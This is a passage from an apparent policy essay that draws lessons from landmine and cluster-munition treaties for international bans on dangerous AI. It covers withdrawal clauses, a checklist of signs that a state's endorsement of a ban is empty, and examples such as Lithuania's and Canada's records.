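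Both conventions delay a withdrawal if the state is at war when the six months end. This keeps members from leaving when they are most tempted to, but it also gives states that expect a war a reason to leave early. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the landmine convention instead. The other parties answered that the treaty doesn't allow this. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, wording that a speaker at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) traced to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty would need a similar limit on withdrawal, perhaps triggered by a crisis or a technological race. A longer notice period, with testing continuing until it ended, would give other states more time to react.

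### Warning signs in an endorsement

A journalist or a diplomat who hears that a government supports a red line can look for these signs that the support may be empty:

- Its officials can't name one existing or planned system that the ban would cover.
- They can't name anything that the state or its companies would have to stop doing.
- Each of their amendments adds another condition that a system must meet before the ban applies.
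- They would ban use but not development or production.
- Their definition depends on what a system's makers intended or expected.
- They want an exemption for a kind of system that nobody has built.
- They declare that the text creates no new obligations.
- They will negotiate only after everyone agrees on a definition, in a forum where they can veto it.

One sign alone is weak evidence that a prohibition is empty. The protocol on blinding lasers has purpose-based wording and doesn't ban production, yet it seems to have done some good. Several signs together are harder to explain innocently. The inability to name a system the prohibition would cover is probably the most telling sign and the easiest to check, because anyone can ask about it at a press conference.

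A state can also support a good ban without giving anything up. Lithuania was among the first to sign the cluster munitions convention, but it had never owned the weapons, according to Handicap International's *Lithuania's dangerous step back* (2024). Just Security reports that in September 2023 Lithuania joined the other parties in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor". Less than a year later, its parliament voted to leave the convention. A government with no advanced AI companies could endorse the strictest AI red line just as easily.

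A state's support for a ban is more convincing if the state accepts the burdens before the ban takes effect. Canada destroyed its stockpile of 92,551 landmines in 1997, before the convention was in force, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A government that is serious about banning self-copying AI could require its laboratories to accept outside tests without waiting for a treaty.
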